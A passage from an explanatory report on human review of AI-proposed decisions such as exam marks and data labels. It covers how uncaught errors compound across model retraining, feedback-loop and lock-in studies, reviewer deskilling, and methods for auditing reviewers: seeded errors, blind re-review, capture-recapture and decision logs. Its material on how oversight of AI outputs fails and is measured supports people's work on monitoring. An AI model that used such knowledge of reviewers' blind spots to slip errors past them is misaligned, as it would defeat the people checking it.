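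Building on unchecked work can lead to more failures later. *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (2026) tested AI agents that write software in stages, and found that the odds of failing a request roughly doubled with each additional unverified mistake in the code it built on. For an agent that would normally fail 20 percent of requests, one such mistake raises the failure rate to about 33 percent and two raise it to 50. Later requests were also harder, but the same requests still failed 9 to 19 percentage points less often when the agents started from the human developers' code. Whether someone had checked the code mattered much more than who wrote it, since agents building on their own verified code did only about 1 point worse on average than on human code.

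Precedents can also include criteria that nobody chose. *Innovating with Generative AI* (2026) points out that a screening AI trained on a panel's past decisions will copy the panel's unwritten preferences and apply them to every new application. It also cites a field experiment by Lane and colleagues in which evaluators received pass/fail recommendations, some with written reasons. The reasons made evaluators more likely to follow the recommendations, especially those to reject, but no better at telling right recommendations from wrong ones.

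Doubts about a proposal can disappear as it is passed on. Suppose a teacher enters a 5 with the comment "check whether the graphical method counts". The spreadsheet carries over the 5 without the comment, and the exam board approves a mark that the teacher considered unsettled. *Executive Judgement in AI-Mediated Decision-Making Environments* (2026) calls this loss "qualification attrition". The paper offers a theory and propositions to test, so how often this happens is unknown. A deadline can also make an unsettled decision final, as when a Community Notes status locks or an official runs out of time to reverse an accepted IPIC recommendation.

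### Errors that nobody can see

Some wrong decisions leave no evidence that they were wrong. A court that denies bail never learns whether the defendant would have come back for trial. *Leveraging Expert Consistency to Improve Algorithmic Decision Support* (2021) gives the example of a child-protection hotline that sees outcomes only for the calls it decides to investigate. Researchers call this the selective labels problem. D'Amour (2025) explains in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions* that the data for evaluating a new system come from the decisions the system is supposed to improve.

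Suppose 1,000 students apply for an advanced course. An AI recommends rejecting 600, and the staff agree. Of the 400 students they admit, 40 fail. Of the 600 they reject, 120 would have passed. The school can see only the 40 failures, so it records an error rate of 10 percent (40 of 400), when the true rate is 16 percent (160 of 1,000). A stricter AI that admitted only the safest 300 would have an even lower recorded error rate, because a smaller share of the admitted students would fail and wrongly rejected students would still not be counted. If the school retrains the AI only on students whose results it knows, the training data will contain no direct evidence about the kind of student the AI rejects.

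The school could find out by admitting a random 5 percent of the students it would otherwise reject, or 30 students. About 6 of them would pass, which would reveal the problem, though only roughly. This is easier in grading and moderation, because the answer or post usually still exists and someone can recheck it without harming anyone.

Routing, which accepts confident labels without review, also hides errors. *Towards Autopilot Labeling for Short Video Content Governance* (2026) describes a working routing system whose designers found that a second model usually repeats the first model's label. *Conformal Annotation with Randomized Expert Review* (2026) instead uses random expert review to control errors in the AI labels for cells that pathologists don't check. It also warns against calibrating the system only once, because the mix of cells changes as the pathologist moves across a slide.

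Nobody can ethically detain or release people at random just to gather data. *Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers* (2023) proposes using differences between officials, since another official might have approved a case that one rejected. This can't help with cases that every official rejects, which *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018) discusses. Another option is to ask experts what would have happened. *Learning Under Treatment-Induced Label Indeterminacy with Expert Annotations of Counterfactual Outcomes* (2026) does this for neurological patients whose treatment decisions made it impossible to observe whether they could have recovered, but the experts' answers are still informed guesses.

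### Across model generations

If a developer trains each new proposer on labels that reviewers approved, uncaught errors can pass from one generation to the next. With e and c as before, and a as the rate of fresh errors that each new model adds:

e(next) = (1 − c)e + a

After enough generations the error rate settles where the reviewers catch as many errors as the new model adds, so c·e = a and

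e = a/c

The table starts from a model with only the fresh errors, at a = 2 percent.

| Catch rate | After 1 retraining | After 5 | After 10 | Settles at |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 2.6% | 2.9% | 2.9% | 2.9% |
| 40% | 3.2% | 4.8% | 5.0% | 5.0% |
| 10% | 3.8% | 9.4% | 13.7% | 20.0% |

With weak review, the error rate rises slowly. A school that checked only the first new version would find a 3.8 percent error rate and might not suspect that it was rising toward 20 percent.

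Unlike the one-round error formula, the model assumes that reviewers never change a correct proposal to an incorrect one. It also assumes that c and a stay constant and that the errors are systematic, so training reproduces them instead of averaging them out. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of research on training with imperfect automatic checkers, supports distinguishing systematic errors from random ones. It reports that random errors mostly slow learning, while systematic errors tied to particular inputs gradually erode accuracy or stay bounded.

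Assuming a constant catch rate is probably too optimistic, because a reviewer has already missed each inherited error. Suppose reviewers catch 70 percent of fresh errors but only 10 percent of inherited ones. The error rate then settles at 8 percent (2 percent fresh and 6 percent inherited), nearly three times the 2.9 percent in the table. A high catch rate on fresh errors can therefore make the process seem more reliable than it is.

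### When the answer key moves too

A school that tests each new model may still miss the decline, because the test may contain the same errors. In the labeling experiment by Schroeder and colleagues, the language models GPT-4 and Llama each scored much higher when the answer key came from people who had seen that model's suggestions. Llama's score rose from 0.44 to 0.79, and GPT-4's rose by about as much.

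The share of GPT-4's proposed labels that a majority of people chose rose from 40 percent without suggestions to 81 to 87 percent with them. With suggestions, people also felt more confident that they understood the task, although they did no better on questions that checked their understanding and worked no faster. Beck and colleagues note that studies reporting good results from AI-suggested labels often measured quality by agreement between annotators, which rises when annotators see the same suggestions.

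The new labels weren't necessarily worse, since the unaided crowd workers often disagreed with one another. People who know the communities might also resist the suggestions more.

An independent standard can change how useful an AI appears. In *Ground Truth Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Annotation* (2026), 51 people classified 50 medical images before and after seeing an AI's output. Their accuracy rose by 4.9 percentage points when measured against the dataset's original labels, but by only 1.5 points when measured against independent radiologists' labels for the 27 unambiguous images. The second comparison excluded 23 images, which changed the mix of cases, so the original labels may not explain the whole difference.

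### Experiments on feedback loops

Glickman and Sharot (2024), in *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, followed a small bias from people to an AI and back. Fifty people saw sets of 12 faces for half a second and judged whether the average expression was more sad or more happy. Exactly half the sets were sadder, but people answered "more sad" 53 percent of the time. An image-recognition network trained on their answers classified 65 percent of new sets as "more sad".

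New participants then judged 300 sets, answering each one before they saw the network's answer. The share of their initial answers that were "more sad" rose from 51 percent in the first block to 61 percent in the last. Judging first therefore doesn't keep people fully independent if they see the AI's answer after every case. When people replaced the network in the chain, the bias did not grow.

The network amplified the bias because people's answers were noisy. When the researchers took correct labels and switched 3 percent of them toward "more sad", the network's bias was also 3 percent. When they gave it random labels with the same small tilt, it called every set sad. The retraining model, which assumes that errors pass on at their original rate, may therefore be too mild. If training multiplies inherited errors by g,

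e(next) = g(1 − c)e + a

and the rate settles only if g(1 − c) is less than 1. With g = 2 and a catch rate of 70 percent, it settles at 5 percent. With a catch rate of 40 percent, it keeps rising until the model runs out of answers to get wrong.

The experiment ran the loop only once and did not train a second network on the last group's answers. It also used ambiguous faces and a simple network. A teacher with a rubric and time to reread an answer is better protected against bias than the participants were. Glickman and Sharot also found that an accurate AI improved people's judgments.

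Qiu, He and colleagues (2025), in *The Lock-in Hypothesis*, modeled many turns of a larger loop. In their model, one AI and N − 1 users try to estimate the same quantity, and each user keeps receiving new, noisy evidence. The AI learns from the users' beliefs with weight λ₁, and the users give the AI's belief weight λ₂, where 1 means they trust it as much as their own. The users treat the AI as an independent source, although it partly repeats what they told it. They therefore count their own evidence twice, and the AI then learns from their inflated confidence. The group locks in to a false value if

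(N − 1) × λ₁ × λ₂ > 1

With 100 users and both weights at 0.05, the result is 0.25, and the group finds the truth. With both at 0.2, the result is 4, and the group becomes certain of a wrong answer even though the new evidence remains sound. For a team of five reviewers, the weights would have to exceed about 0.45 for this to happen.

The model depends on people never realizing that the AI is echoing them. Qiu and colleagues also acknowledge that fact-checking and AI abilities not learned from people can work against lock-in. In their simulations, 100 copies of a small language model played people consulting an authority and converged on extreme opinions, but this is weak evidence about real people.

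They also analyzed records of real conversations with ChatGPT. The variety of moral, political and religious ideas in users' messages tended to turn downward when a new version replaced an old one. Over the whole period, though, variety on the main measure fell among GPT-4 users and rose among GPT-3.5 users. When the researchers followed individual users, all six measures suggested a loss of variety, but only two of the results were statistically significant. They say they don't know why the drops happened, and less variety doesn't mean that people's beliefs are false. The study gives good reason to watch for lock-in but doesn't establish that chatbots are causing it.

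### Do reviewers lose their skill?

Catch rates could also fall because reviewers get less practice at judging unaided. *Augmentation or erosion?* found direct evidence of this among clinicians in only one study, by Budzyń and colleagues in 2025. The study covered 1,443 colonoscopies that 19 experienced doctors in Poland performed without AI. The doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancer, in 28.4 percent of these colonoscopies in the three months before their centers introduced AI, and in 22.4 percent in the three months after.

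Critics have offered other explanations. Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, notes that the patients differed between the two periods and that the study did not report how long doctors spent inspecting the bowel. Venet Osmani, in Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), points out that the total number of colonoscopies rose from 795 to 1,382, so the doctors may have been tired or rushed. He also doubts that people with decades of experience could lose a skill in three months.

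The average number of adenomas per examination fell from 0.54 to 0.43, or 20 percent, about the same relative drop as in the main result. The drop was not statistically significant, which *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) reports as difficult to reconcile with a real loss of skill. This common criticism is weaker than the previous one, because the study was probably too small to confirm the drop. However, the number of advanced adenomas didn't change at all.

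A newer trial, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026), found no lasting loss of skill. It followed 13 doctors in Norway through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period with AI. Experienced doctors found at least one polyp of 5 millimeters or more in 28.3 percent of examinations before the AI period and 27.2 percent after. Inexperienced doctors improved from 31.9 to 39.5 percent with the AI, then fell to 36.3 percent without it, which was not significantly different from their starting rate.

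The Polish doctors were still using AI on other patients when they did the unaided examinations, while the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it. Any loss of skill may therefore fade once doctors stop using AI, as Pedersen and colleagues suggest. Their result for experienced doctors doesn't rule out a moderate loss, since it is compatible with a drop to about 23 percent. Both studies, like the research on rare errors, concern visual search.

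In a letter, *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) argue that doctors may be moving their attention to other parts of the job, and that this becomes unsafe only if hospitals fail to preserve the skills needed when the AI is absent or wrong. They recommend regular work with the AI switched off and separate audits of performance with and without it. In a reply printed alongside the letter, Budzyń and colleagues called their study hypothesis-generating.

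### Keeping decisions open

A department can label a disputed ruling as provisional, make someone responsible for it, and set a review date. The most important detail is what happens if nobody acts by then. If the ruling becomes permanent, the review date is in effect a deadline for objections. It is safer to stop using the ruling as a precedent or as training data until someone confirms it. The evidence for this is indirect and comes mainly from DeepRewind's success in undoing conclusions that later evidence contradicted.

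Having people judge a random share of cases without AI keeps them in practice and supplies labels that the AI hasn't influenced. At the earlier rates of 4 minutes to mark an answer from scratch and 1.5 minutes to check a proposal, marking 5 percent of 1,000 answers unaided would add about two hours to the 25 needed to check proposals for all of them. *WhoSaidIt* (2026) describes an annotation project that showed people the AI's labels only after they had given their own, which preserved the unaided labels and still let them use the AI's labels to find things they had overlooked. But the drift in the faces experiment suggests that at least some of the people who supply test labels should rarely work with the AI.

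Those labels also have to stay out of training. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) recommends hiding some data from anything that proposes changes to the system. Otherwise developers will gradually tune the system to the test, and its score will become a less reliable measure of how it handles new cases.

Every approved label should carry a record of which model version proposed it, which rubric version applied, and whether the reviewer saw the proposal before judging. Developers could then avoid treating an AI-influenced label as independent evidence, which is the mistake that drives lock-in in Qiu and colleagues' model. *CALICO* (2026) describes software that does part of this. It turns reviewers' comments into guidance tied to a version of the coding rules, shows reviewers the proposed change to the AI's instructions, and saves a new version only if they approve.

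A good record can't replace the original work. In *Evidence Lock Before Commitment*, Singh (2026) had AI judges extract evidence from two answers and then choose between the answers using only that evidence. Their agreement with human preferences was 4 to 6 percentage points lower than that of judges that did everything in one step. People might do better, but an appeals panel should still reread the student's answer.

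When a proposer turns out to be faulty, the record shows which decisions to reopen. If version 3 of a grader misread minus signs, the school can list the marks that version proposed on questions where signs matter. Without such a record, other models can help find suspicious labels. *English Word Sense Disambiguation in 2026* (2026) used this method on a test of whether software can tell which meaning of a word a sentence uses. A panel of models ranked 4,917 items by how strongly their answers contradicted the existing label, and people reviewed only the most suspicious ones. Models that share the old label's mistake won't contradict it, so the paper suggests also checking a random sample of items the panel didn't flag.

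### The case for finality

Reopening decisions has drawbacks. Students need to know their grades before they accept a university place, and a moderator can't argue about the same post forever. Reopening can also make decisions inconsistent. If a department changes a slightly flawed rubric halfway through marking, two students with identical answers get different marks, which may be less fair than applying the flawed rubric to everyone.

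A second review also introduces mistakes. Suppose 1 percent of 10,000 marks are wrong, and the school reopens them all. The earlier reviewer, who catches 60 percent of wrong marks and spoils 2 percent of right ones, would repair 60 marks and spoil 198. But if the school reopens only the 500 marks that a known fault could have affected, and 30 percent of those are wrong, the same reviewer would repair 90 and spoil 7. This is a strong argument for reopening narrowly, and it makes good records more valuable because they help identify the affected marks.

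A school can avoid much of the conflict by separating a mark from its later uses. Suppose a student received a 5 and the appeal deadline has passed. If the correct mark is an 8, the school can still raise it. If the correct mark is a 2, the school can leave the 5 on the transcript but remove it from the next model's training data and stop citing it as a precedent.

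## Auditing the reviewers and the workflow

The approval rate is the easiest number to get from a review system, because the software records every click anyway, but a high rate doesn't by itself show that the AI is accurate. If a school's teachers approved 98 percent of the AI's marks, they may have accepted nearly everything without reading it.

Reviewers reject a proposal either because it is wrong and they notice, or because it is right and they don't realize it. With the AI's error rate e, the catch rate c and the wrongful change rate o,

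rejection rate = e·c + (1 − e)o

Two very different workflows can therefore have almost the same rejection rate.

| Per 10,000 proposals | Workflow A | Workflow B |
|---|---|---|
| AI's error rate (e) | 1% | 20% |
| Catch rate (c) | 30% | 10% |
| Wrongful change rate (o) | 2% | 0.3% |
| Rejections | 228 | 224 |
| Rejections that were justified | 30 | 200 |
| Errors left after review | 268 | 1,824 |

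Checking only the rejections would be even more misleading. In workflow B, 89 percent of rejections are justified, compared with 13 percent in A, so a manager who looked only at those cases would prefer B, even though it leaves nearly seven times as many errors. A trend in the approval rate is also hard to interpret, because rejections fall both when the AI improves and when reviewers stop paying attention.

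An auditor needs other evidence, and each way of getting it has a blind spot.

| Method | What it measures | Main cost | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seeded errors | The catch rate for the planted kinds of error | Writing realistic errors | Wrongful changes, and errors nobody thought to plant |
| Blind re-review of a random sample | Errors by the AI and by the reviewers | A full judgment for each case | Mistakes the auditor shares |
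| Two independent reviewers | Roughly how many errors neither found | Two full reviews | Errors too hard for both |
| Appeals and reversals | Errors that somebody contested | Very little | Errors in people's favor |
| Time per decision | Whether the reviewer had time to check | Almost nothing | Whether the reviewer did check |
| Same case with and without the proposal | How far the proposal moves reviewers | Extra judgments | Mistakes people make either way |

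### Seeded errors

To seed an error, an auditor takes a case with a known answer, attaches a wrong proposal and slips the case into a reviewer's ordinary queue. The software records the reviewer's response and removes the case before it reaches a gradebook or a training set. The share of seeded errors that reviewers catch is an estimate of c.

If reviewers catch 60 of 100 seeded errors, the 95 percent interval for their catch rate, c, is roughly 50 to 69 percent. For an AI that makes 1,000 errors in 10,000 proposals, reviewers would miss somewhere between 310 and 500 of them. With 400 seeded errors and the same 60 percent catch rate, the interval narrows to about 55 to 65 percent.

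The interval accounts only for chance, and the choice of planted errors can matter more. In the emissions experiment by Beck and colleagues, people caught garbled digits far more often than errors that required knowing the reporting rules, so an auditor could get a high or low catch rate by choosing what to plant. *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* (2026) says more generally that seeded errors measure detection of the planted kinds, "not of errors no one thought to seed". It is safer to plant copies of mistakes the AI has made and report the catch rate separately for each kind.

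Good seeded errors are also hard to write. *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?* (2026) describes a test with 100 errors planted in research papers, ten to a paper, from a list of 62 types. The first set was so basic that AI reviewers immediately reached the top of the scale. Harder errors required deleting text as well as inserting mistakes. In one paper, the researchers removed the sentence that explained how the main outcome was calculated. A school could similarly test its reviewers by giving full marks to a proof with a missing step.

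A reviewer who rejects everything catches every seed, so the queue also needs known correct proposals. But a hundred of these won't measure o very well. If reviewers wrongly overturn two of them, the interval for o runs from about 0.6 to 7 percent, which includes both harmless and very destructive reviewers.

Seeding errors into the queue changes the reviewers' job as well as measuring their performance. If an AI is wrong 1 percent of the time and the auditor adds seeded errors equal to 3 percent of the queue, reviewers see about four times as many errors as before. People miss a larger share of errors when errors are rare, so steady seeding probably raises the catch rate. It probably also raises the rate at which reviewers wrongly change correct proposals. An auditor who seeds errors for one week and then stops may well overestimate how many errors reviewers catch the rest of the year.

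### How airports do it

Airports have long seeded errors through threat image projection. The software inserts a stored X-ray image of a gun, bomb or knife into the image of a passenger's bag, typically for 1 to 4 percent of bags. A screener who suspects something presses a button and learns at once whether the item was artificial. If it was, the screener checks the bag again without it; otherwise, staff inspect the bag further.

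*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2015/1998* (2015), as it stood in January 2020, contains rules for testing airport screeners with artificial items that would suit a grading system quite well. The software must not signal that an artificial item is coming, and it must show screeners afterward whether they found it. Each screener logs in with a personal identifier, and the system keeps individual results for at least 12 months. A named administrator manages the settings, and the national authority checks that the images are realistic and up to date. Where an airport projects images of whole bags, a screener should not see the same one again within 12 months.

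Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues (2025), in *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, tested whether the scores predict how well screeners detect real items. They compared scores from about 1.2 million projected threats, shown to 728 screeners at one European airport over four years, with the results of 1,184 covert tests in which people tried to smuggle real prohibited items through. A screener whose projection score was one standard deviation higher had nearly 1.5 times the odds of passing a covert test. But screeners found projected items more often than smuggled ones, so someone who scores 90 percent will probably catch less than 90 percent of real threats.

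Distinguishing one person from another by score also takes many seeds. Buser and colleagues measured the score's reliability, the share of its variation that comes from real differences between screeners rather than luck. In the earlier part of the study, about 100 projections per screener gave a reliability of 0.7, which is enough for comparing groups. Decisions about individuals, such as compulsory retraining, call for at least 0.8. The average score later rose above 90 percent, perhaps because screeners had improved or come to know the images, which left less room to distinguish between screeners. By the final half-year, a reliability of 0.7 took 189 projections per screener, and 0.9 would have taken 728, more than any screener saw.

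Reliability changes with the number of seeds in a predictable way:

new reliability = k·r / (1 + (k − 1)r)

r is the old reliability and k is the new number of seeds divided by the old number. Suppose a teacher reviews 500 marks a term and 3 percent are seeds. That gives 15 seeds, compared with the airport's 100, so k is 0.15 and the reliability is only about 0.26. If teachers differ about as much as screeners do, ranking them on such a score would mostly reflect chance. The school could still pool the teachers' results to judge the workflow.

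Some projected threats look fake. *Evaluating Artifact Effects in Threat Image Projection for X-Ray Baggage Screening* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2025) reports that about one image in six showed an item at an odd angle to everything around it, and that the 83 screeners in the experiment found such items more easily. It estimates that without this flaw the airport's miss rate would have been 12.8 percent instead of 11.7. The distortion is small, but reviewers could similarly spot a seeded mark if its wording or formatting were unusual.

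The airport's data also lacked a usable count of false alarms. Screeners reject many bags for ordinary reasons, such as too much liquid, and the system didn't separate these rejections from mistaken ones. Showing screeners pictures of whole bags known to be harmless would provide that count, much as showing reviewers marks known to be correct would in a school.

### Blind re-review

In a blind re-review, the auditor draws past decisions at random and has a skilled person judge the cases again without seeing the proposal or the outcome. The sample must include approvals, because they contain every error that reviewers missed. In 200 approvals from each workflow, an auditor would expect to find one or two wrong answers in A and about 37 in B, a difference that the approval rate did not show.

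Both workflows produce few enough rejections for an auditor to re-judge them all. In B, the auditor would find that 200 of the 224 rejections were justified. The 37 errors in the sample of 200 approvals imply that reviewers missed about 1,800 errors, so the AI made about 2,000 and reviewers caught about a tenth of them. Re-judging about 425 cases at 4 minutes each takes about 28 hours, compared with the 250 hours spent reviewing the original 10,000 proposals at 1.5 minutes each.

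If an auditor finds no errors in a sample of 200 approvals, the true error rate could still be as high as 1.5 percent, or nearly 150 errors among the approvals in A.

The auditor makes mistakes too. Lyberg mentions coders who changed more than 10 percent of their own codes when they saw the same material again after a break. If an auditor errs in 3 percent of cases and the workflow in 1 percent, the auditor will be wrong in most of their disagreements. A third person should therefore settle each disagreement without knowing which answer came from the audit.

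Hiding the earlier decision from the checker is worth the trouble. In *An Overview of the Quality Control Program*, Harris calculates how an inspection plan performs when the checker sees the original codes and overlooks half of the errors. The plan samples 90 codes and accepts the batch if no more than seven are wrong. A batch with a 14 percent error rate should pass only 5.3 percent of the time, but with that checker it passes 70.6 percent of the time.

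### Estimating the errors nobody found

Two people who independently check the same cases can give a rough count of the errors that both missed. The method, capture-recapture, comes from counting wild animals. If the reviewers find n₁ and n₂ errors, with m in common,

estimated total = n₁ × n₂ / m

Suppose Ana finds 60 errors and Ben finds 50, and 40 are on both lists. Ana found 40 of Ben's 50, or 80 percent. If she also found 80 percent of all the errors, there are 75 in total. Together they found 70 different errors, so about five remain.

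The calculation underestimates the total number of errors when the reviews aren't independent. If Ben has seen Ana's list, he will tend to confirm what she found and search less for new errors, so their lists will overlap more. If 48 of his 50 errors are also on her list, the formula gives a total of 62.5, and the two reviewers seem to have missed almost nothing.

Even when reviewers work independently, the estimate is usually too low because they find the same easy errors, so it is best read as a minimum. For example, two reviewers might each have a 90 percent chance of catching each of 50 easy errors and a 20 percent chance of catching each of 50 hard ones. Each would find about 55 errors, with 42 or 43 in common, and the formula would give a total of about 71 when the true total is 100.

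False alarms, by contrast, raise the estimate. If each list also contains five of them, and none appears on both lists, the estimate in the first example rises from 75 to about 89. Someone has to verify the lists before applying the formula.

Two AI checkers could supply the lists more cheaply if they missed errors independently of each other. *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?* reports that the errors different models catch are surprisingly uncorrelated, but Kim, Garg and colleagues found strong overlap in models' wrong answers on multiple-choice tests. The auditor should therefore first test the pair on seeded errors and count how many both miss.

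### Six people and 8,973 death certificates

The mortality-coding study by Harris and French is unusually useful because it ran several checking systems on the same records. In the 1970s, about 26 clerks at the US National Center for Health Statistics assigned disease codes to the causes listed on nearly two million death certificates a year. Harris and French picked 30 of the 472 work lots from July 1974 to March 1975 and used the 10 percent of certificates in each that the center had already selected for quality control.

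Six people coded each certificate in the sample. The original coder and two others, who coded independently, had done so in the normal course of work. For the study, a dependent verifier then checked the original coder's work. One expert coded with access to the original code and one of the two independent codes, and another expert coded without seeing anyone's work. The experts could enter more than one acceptable code.

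| Checking system | Estimated error rate of the original coders |
|---|---|
| Independent expert | 4.27% |
| Majority of three independent coders | 3.75% |
| Dependent verifier | 3.67% |
| Two independent coders, with an expert settling disagreements | 3.05% |

Harris and French treated 4.27 percent as the best estimate of the true error rate. The independent expert's codes at first implied 5.37 percent, but she had wrongly attributed 303 errors to the original coders.

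The 3.05 percent comes from the expert who saw earlier codes, but it includes only her findings in the 2,055 cases, out of 27,952, where the two coders had differed. Harris and French restricted the count because in a real system of this type she would see only disagreements. She reviewed all the certificates, and her full count, after a similar correction, gives 3.60 percent. About a quarter of the errors she charged were in codes on which both coders had agreed, so a workflow that calls in a third person only for disagreements would have missed those errors.

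The dependent verifiers' uncorrected estimate of the error rate was 4.24 percent, close to the independent expert's 4.27 percent, but only because two kinds of mistake happened to nearly cancel out. The verifiers found 811 of the original coders' 1,180 errors. The 369 errors they missed were almost offset by 357 correct codes they marked as wrong, which brought their total to 1,168. An audit that compared only the totals would have rated them almost perfect, even though they caught only 69 percent of the errors.

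That is still high for dependent review, and the conditions explain much of it. The ten verifiers were among the best coders in the unit. They knew they were part of a special project and that someone would examine their work. They also had no production targets, whereas in 1973 the center had paid significant cash awards for high output.

The study's rules also inflated their count. In ordinary work a verifier could change an ambiguous code without charging the original coder with an error, but in the study every change counted as an error. Harris and French subtracted 156 such cases to get the 3.67 percent in the table.

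These conditions would be hard to maintain in daily work. The best coders are more useful doing the original coding, and offices often choose dependent review because they are short of time. Checking the checkers takes another person, which uses up most of the savings. The center's own records suggest how ordinary dependent review performed. Dependent review put the error rate at 2.5 percent for 1973, while independent review, with nearly the same staff and instructions, put it at 3.2 percent for 1974.

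The code chosen by a majority of the three independent coders was right about 98 percent of the time overall, but when one coder dissented, the independent expert accepted the majority's code in only about 80 percent of cases. The experts seldom agreed on which certificates had more than one acceptable code. At least one expert entered several codes for 684 certificates, but both did so for only 114. An audit should let judges mark a case as having more than one acceptable answer, or it will count reasonable differences as errors.

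### Appeals, timing and paired tests

Appeals are easy to count, but they seldom reveal errors in a student's favor. Fewer appeals could mean better marking or a more discouraging appeal form. The share of appeals that succeed is also hard to interpret if the person who hears them sees the original mark first, so a school should have someone re-mark a few of them blind.

Time per decision can show that a check didn't happen. A teacher who approves a two-page answer in three seconds hasn't read it. Forty seconds proves very little, because the teacher may have been doing something else. Records of what the reviewer opened are more informative. *Counting the Bandages* (2026) tested an AI reviewer that checked financial drafts by looking up lines in company accounts. The reviewer caught about a third of the planted errors with one look-up and all of them with nine. When the researchers told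 it that 3 percent of drafts contained an error, although the true rate was 30 percent, it made an average of 7.2 fewer look-ups. The experiment involved no human reviewers, but it suggests that a stated error rate can change how much a reviewer checks, and that a log of look-ups would show the change.

Both measures are better for choosing cases to re-review than for rewarding people. Once teachers know that the school times their reviews, some will leave the page open to increase the recorded time.

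Paired tests measure the influence of the proposal itself. The auditor takes old answers, so that no student's mark is at stake, and gives them to randomly chosen groups of teachers. One group sees no proposal, another sees a proposed 5 and a third sees a proposed 8. The pull of the proposal is

pull = (average mark with the 8 − average mark with the 5) / (8 − 5)

If the averages are 7.4 and 6.2, the pull is 0.4. Unlike the weight of advice, this measure doesn't require each teacher to record a first judgment. If the school knows the right mark, it can also use the group without a proposal to check whether teachers would have been more accurate alone. Teachers may take more care when they know they are being tested, so the auditor should hide the test cases in normal work where possible.

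### What to record for each decision

None of these methods works well if the system stores only the final mark. An auditor would need the following entries whether or not the law requires them. In the example, a teacher first gave an 8 and then saw the AI's 5.

| Entry | Example | Use in an audit |
|---|---|---|
| Proposal | 5 out of 10, confidence 0.42 | Measuring the AI's own errors after someone changes the mark |
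| Versions | Grader 3.1, rubric of May 4 | Finding other marks with the same fault |
| Route | Sent to a teacher because of low confidence | Separating reviewed marks from automatic ones |
| What the reviewer saw, and when | The answer, then the proposed 5, without reasons | Telling dependent from independent judgments |
| Who decided | Teacher 14, with authority to change marks | Checking that a person with the right to decide did so |
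| Changes | First mark 8, final mark 6 | Measuring how far the proposal moved the teacher |
| Reason | "Graphical method only partly justified" | Finding gaps in the rubric |
| Effort | 95 seconds, opened the student's photo | Choosing cases to re-review |
| Later events | Appeal upheld, mark raised to 8 | Linking an error to the conditions that produced it |

The system should save what the reviewer saw on screen, since a software update can change the display without anyone recording it. It should add corrections as new entries and keep the old ones unchanged. A separate file, hidden from reviewers, should list which cases were planted to test them. The written reason is the weakest evidence in the record, because a teacher can write a good one after simply following the AI.

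Such a log also records how people work, minute by minute. If managers use it to discipline individuals based on 15 seeds, teachers will have good reason to resist the audit. Reporting results for the whole group instead avoids much of this problem and, given the reliability figures, loses little useful information.

### Who runs the audit and who acts on it

The people who run a workflow shouldn't be the only ones testing it. *Aviation Security* (2016), a report by the US Congress's watchdog agency, the GAO, describes how the Transportation Security Administration (TSA) hired a contractor to repeat covert tests that local staff had been running. Across the 40 airports tested, screeners did worse on the contractor's tests, so the earlier pass rates had probably been too high. Local testers had trouble finding people the screeners wouldn't recognize. The TSA later said the gap had narrowed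 after it discussed the contractor's findings with the airports.

The agency also had gaps in its threat image data. In fiscal year 2013 nearly 14 percent of airports reported no results, partly because of incompatible software and machines that couldn't upload results automatically. Local managers used the scores to decide who needed training, but nobody analyzed them nationally for weaknesses that many airports shared. GAO also found that the TSA didn't track whether airports carried out the recommendations from covert tests. In October 2016 the TSA issued new procedures for collecting the image data, according to GAO's follow-up.

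In a school system, an exam office outside the department could sensibly choose the samples, hold the list of seeds and receive the raw results. The AI's supplier can help explain errors but shouldn't select the cases. The auditors need testing too. *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* points out that an audit's accuracy depends on whether the auditors have kept their skills, though safety plans often assume a human audit will reveal any problem it examines. The paper recommends scoring auditors repeatedly on known errors.

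Someone must also have the power to act, and should decide beforehand what result will trigger action. In the mortality-coding office, if a coder's estimated error rate exceeded 5 percent, another clerk recoded the entire lot. A school could decide that if blind re-review puts the error rate above a set limit, teachers will re-mark the affected questions and the AI will stop settling those marks alone.

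The sample has to be large enough for the rule to work. When the center switched to smaller samples and two coders in 1982, it cut the staff time spent measuring quality by 75 percent. By Harris's figures, a batch with a 10 percent error rate had almost no chance of passing under the old plan and a 30 percent chance under the new one. The center accepted this risk because its coding had been good for years. A school with a new AI grader has no such record and should start with the larger sample.

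## Showing in law that a person made the decision

Many laws that protect people from automated decisions apply only when a machine decides alone. If a teacher's click to approve an AI's mark makes it a human decision, the student may lose rights that would come with a fully automatic mark. Organizations therefore have a legal reason to have a person approve the result, whether or not that person changes anything.

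Lawmakers and courts have responded by asking what the person did. Their tests differ in strictness and in who must provide the proof.

| Rule | What the person has to do | Who has to show it |
|---|---|---|
| GDPR Article 22 (EU) | Have real influence on the result | The organization |
| Articles 22A to 22D (UK) | Be meaningfully involved in taking the decision | The organization |
| *Tameside* duty (UK public bodies) | Take reasonable steps to get the relevant information | Whoever challenges the decision must show a failure |
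| AI Act Article 14 (EU) | Understand the system and be able to override it | Mainly the system's provider |
| California's privacy regulations | Analyze the output and other information, with authority to change the decision | Presumably the business |
| Colorado's 2026 rules | Review substantial information besides the output | The organization, against a presumption |

### The GDPR and the SCHUFA judgment

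Article 22 of the GDPR, the EU's data-protection law, gives people a right not to be subject to decisions "based solely on automated processing" that have legal or similarly significant effects. Failing an exam would probably be significant enough if the student lost a university place as a result. An organization can still fully automate a decision with such effects if a contract makes it necessary, a law authorizes it or the person explicitly consents. When it relies on a contract or consent, it must let the person ask for human intervention, give their side and contest the result.

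In guidelines from 2018, the EU's data-protection authorities required human involvement to come from someone who has the authority and competence to change the decision and who considers all the relevant data. A person who routinely applies the machine's results without influencing them doesn't count. If any click counted, the word "solely" would make the right nearly worthless. The authorities also told organizations to record how much people are involved and at what stage. The GDPR makes organizations responsible for demonstrating compliance, so a school couldn't rely on its teachers' signatures alone.

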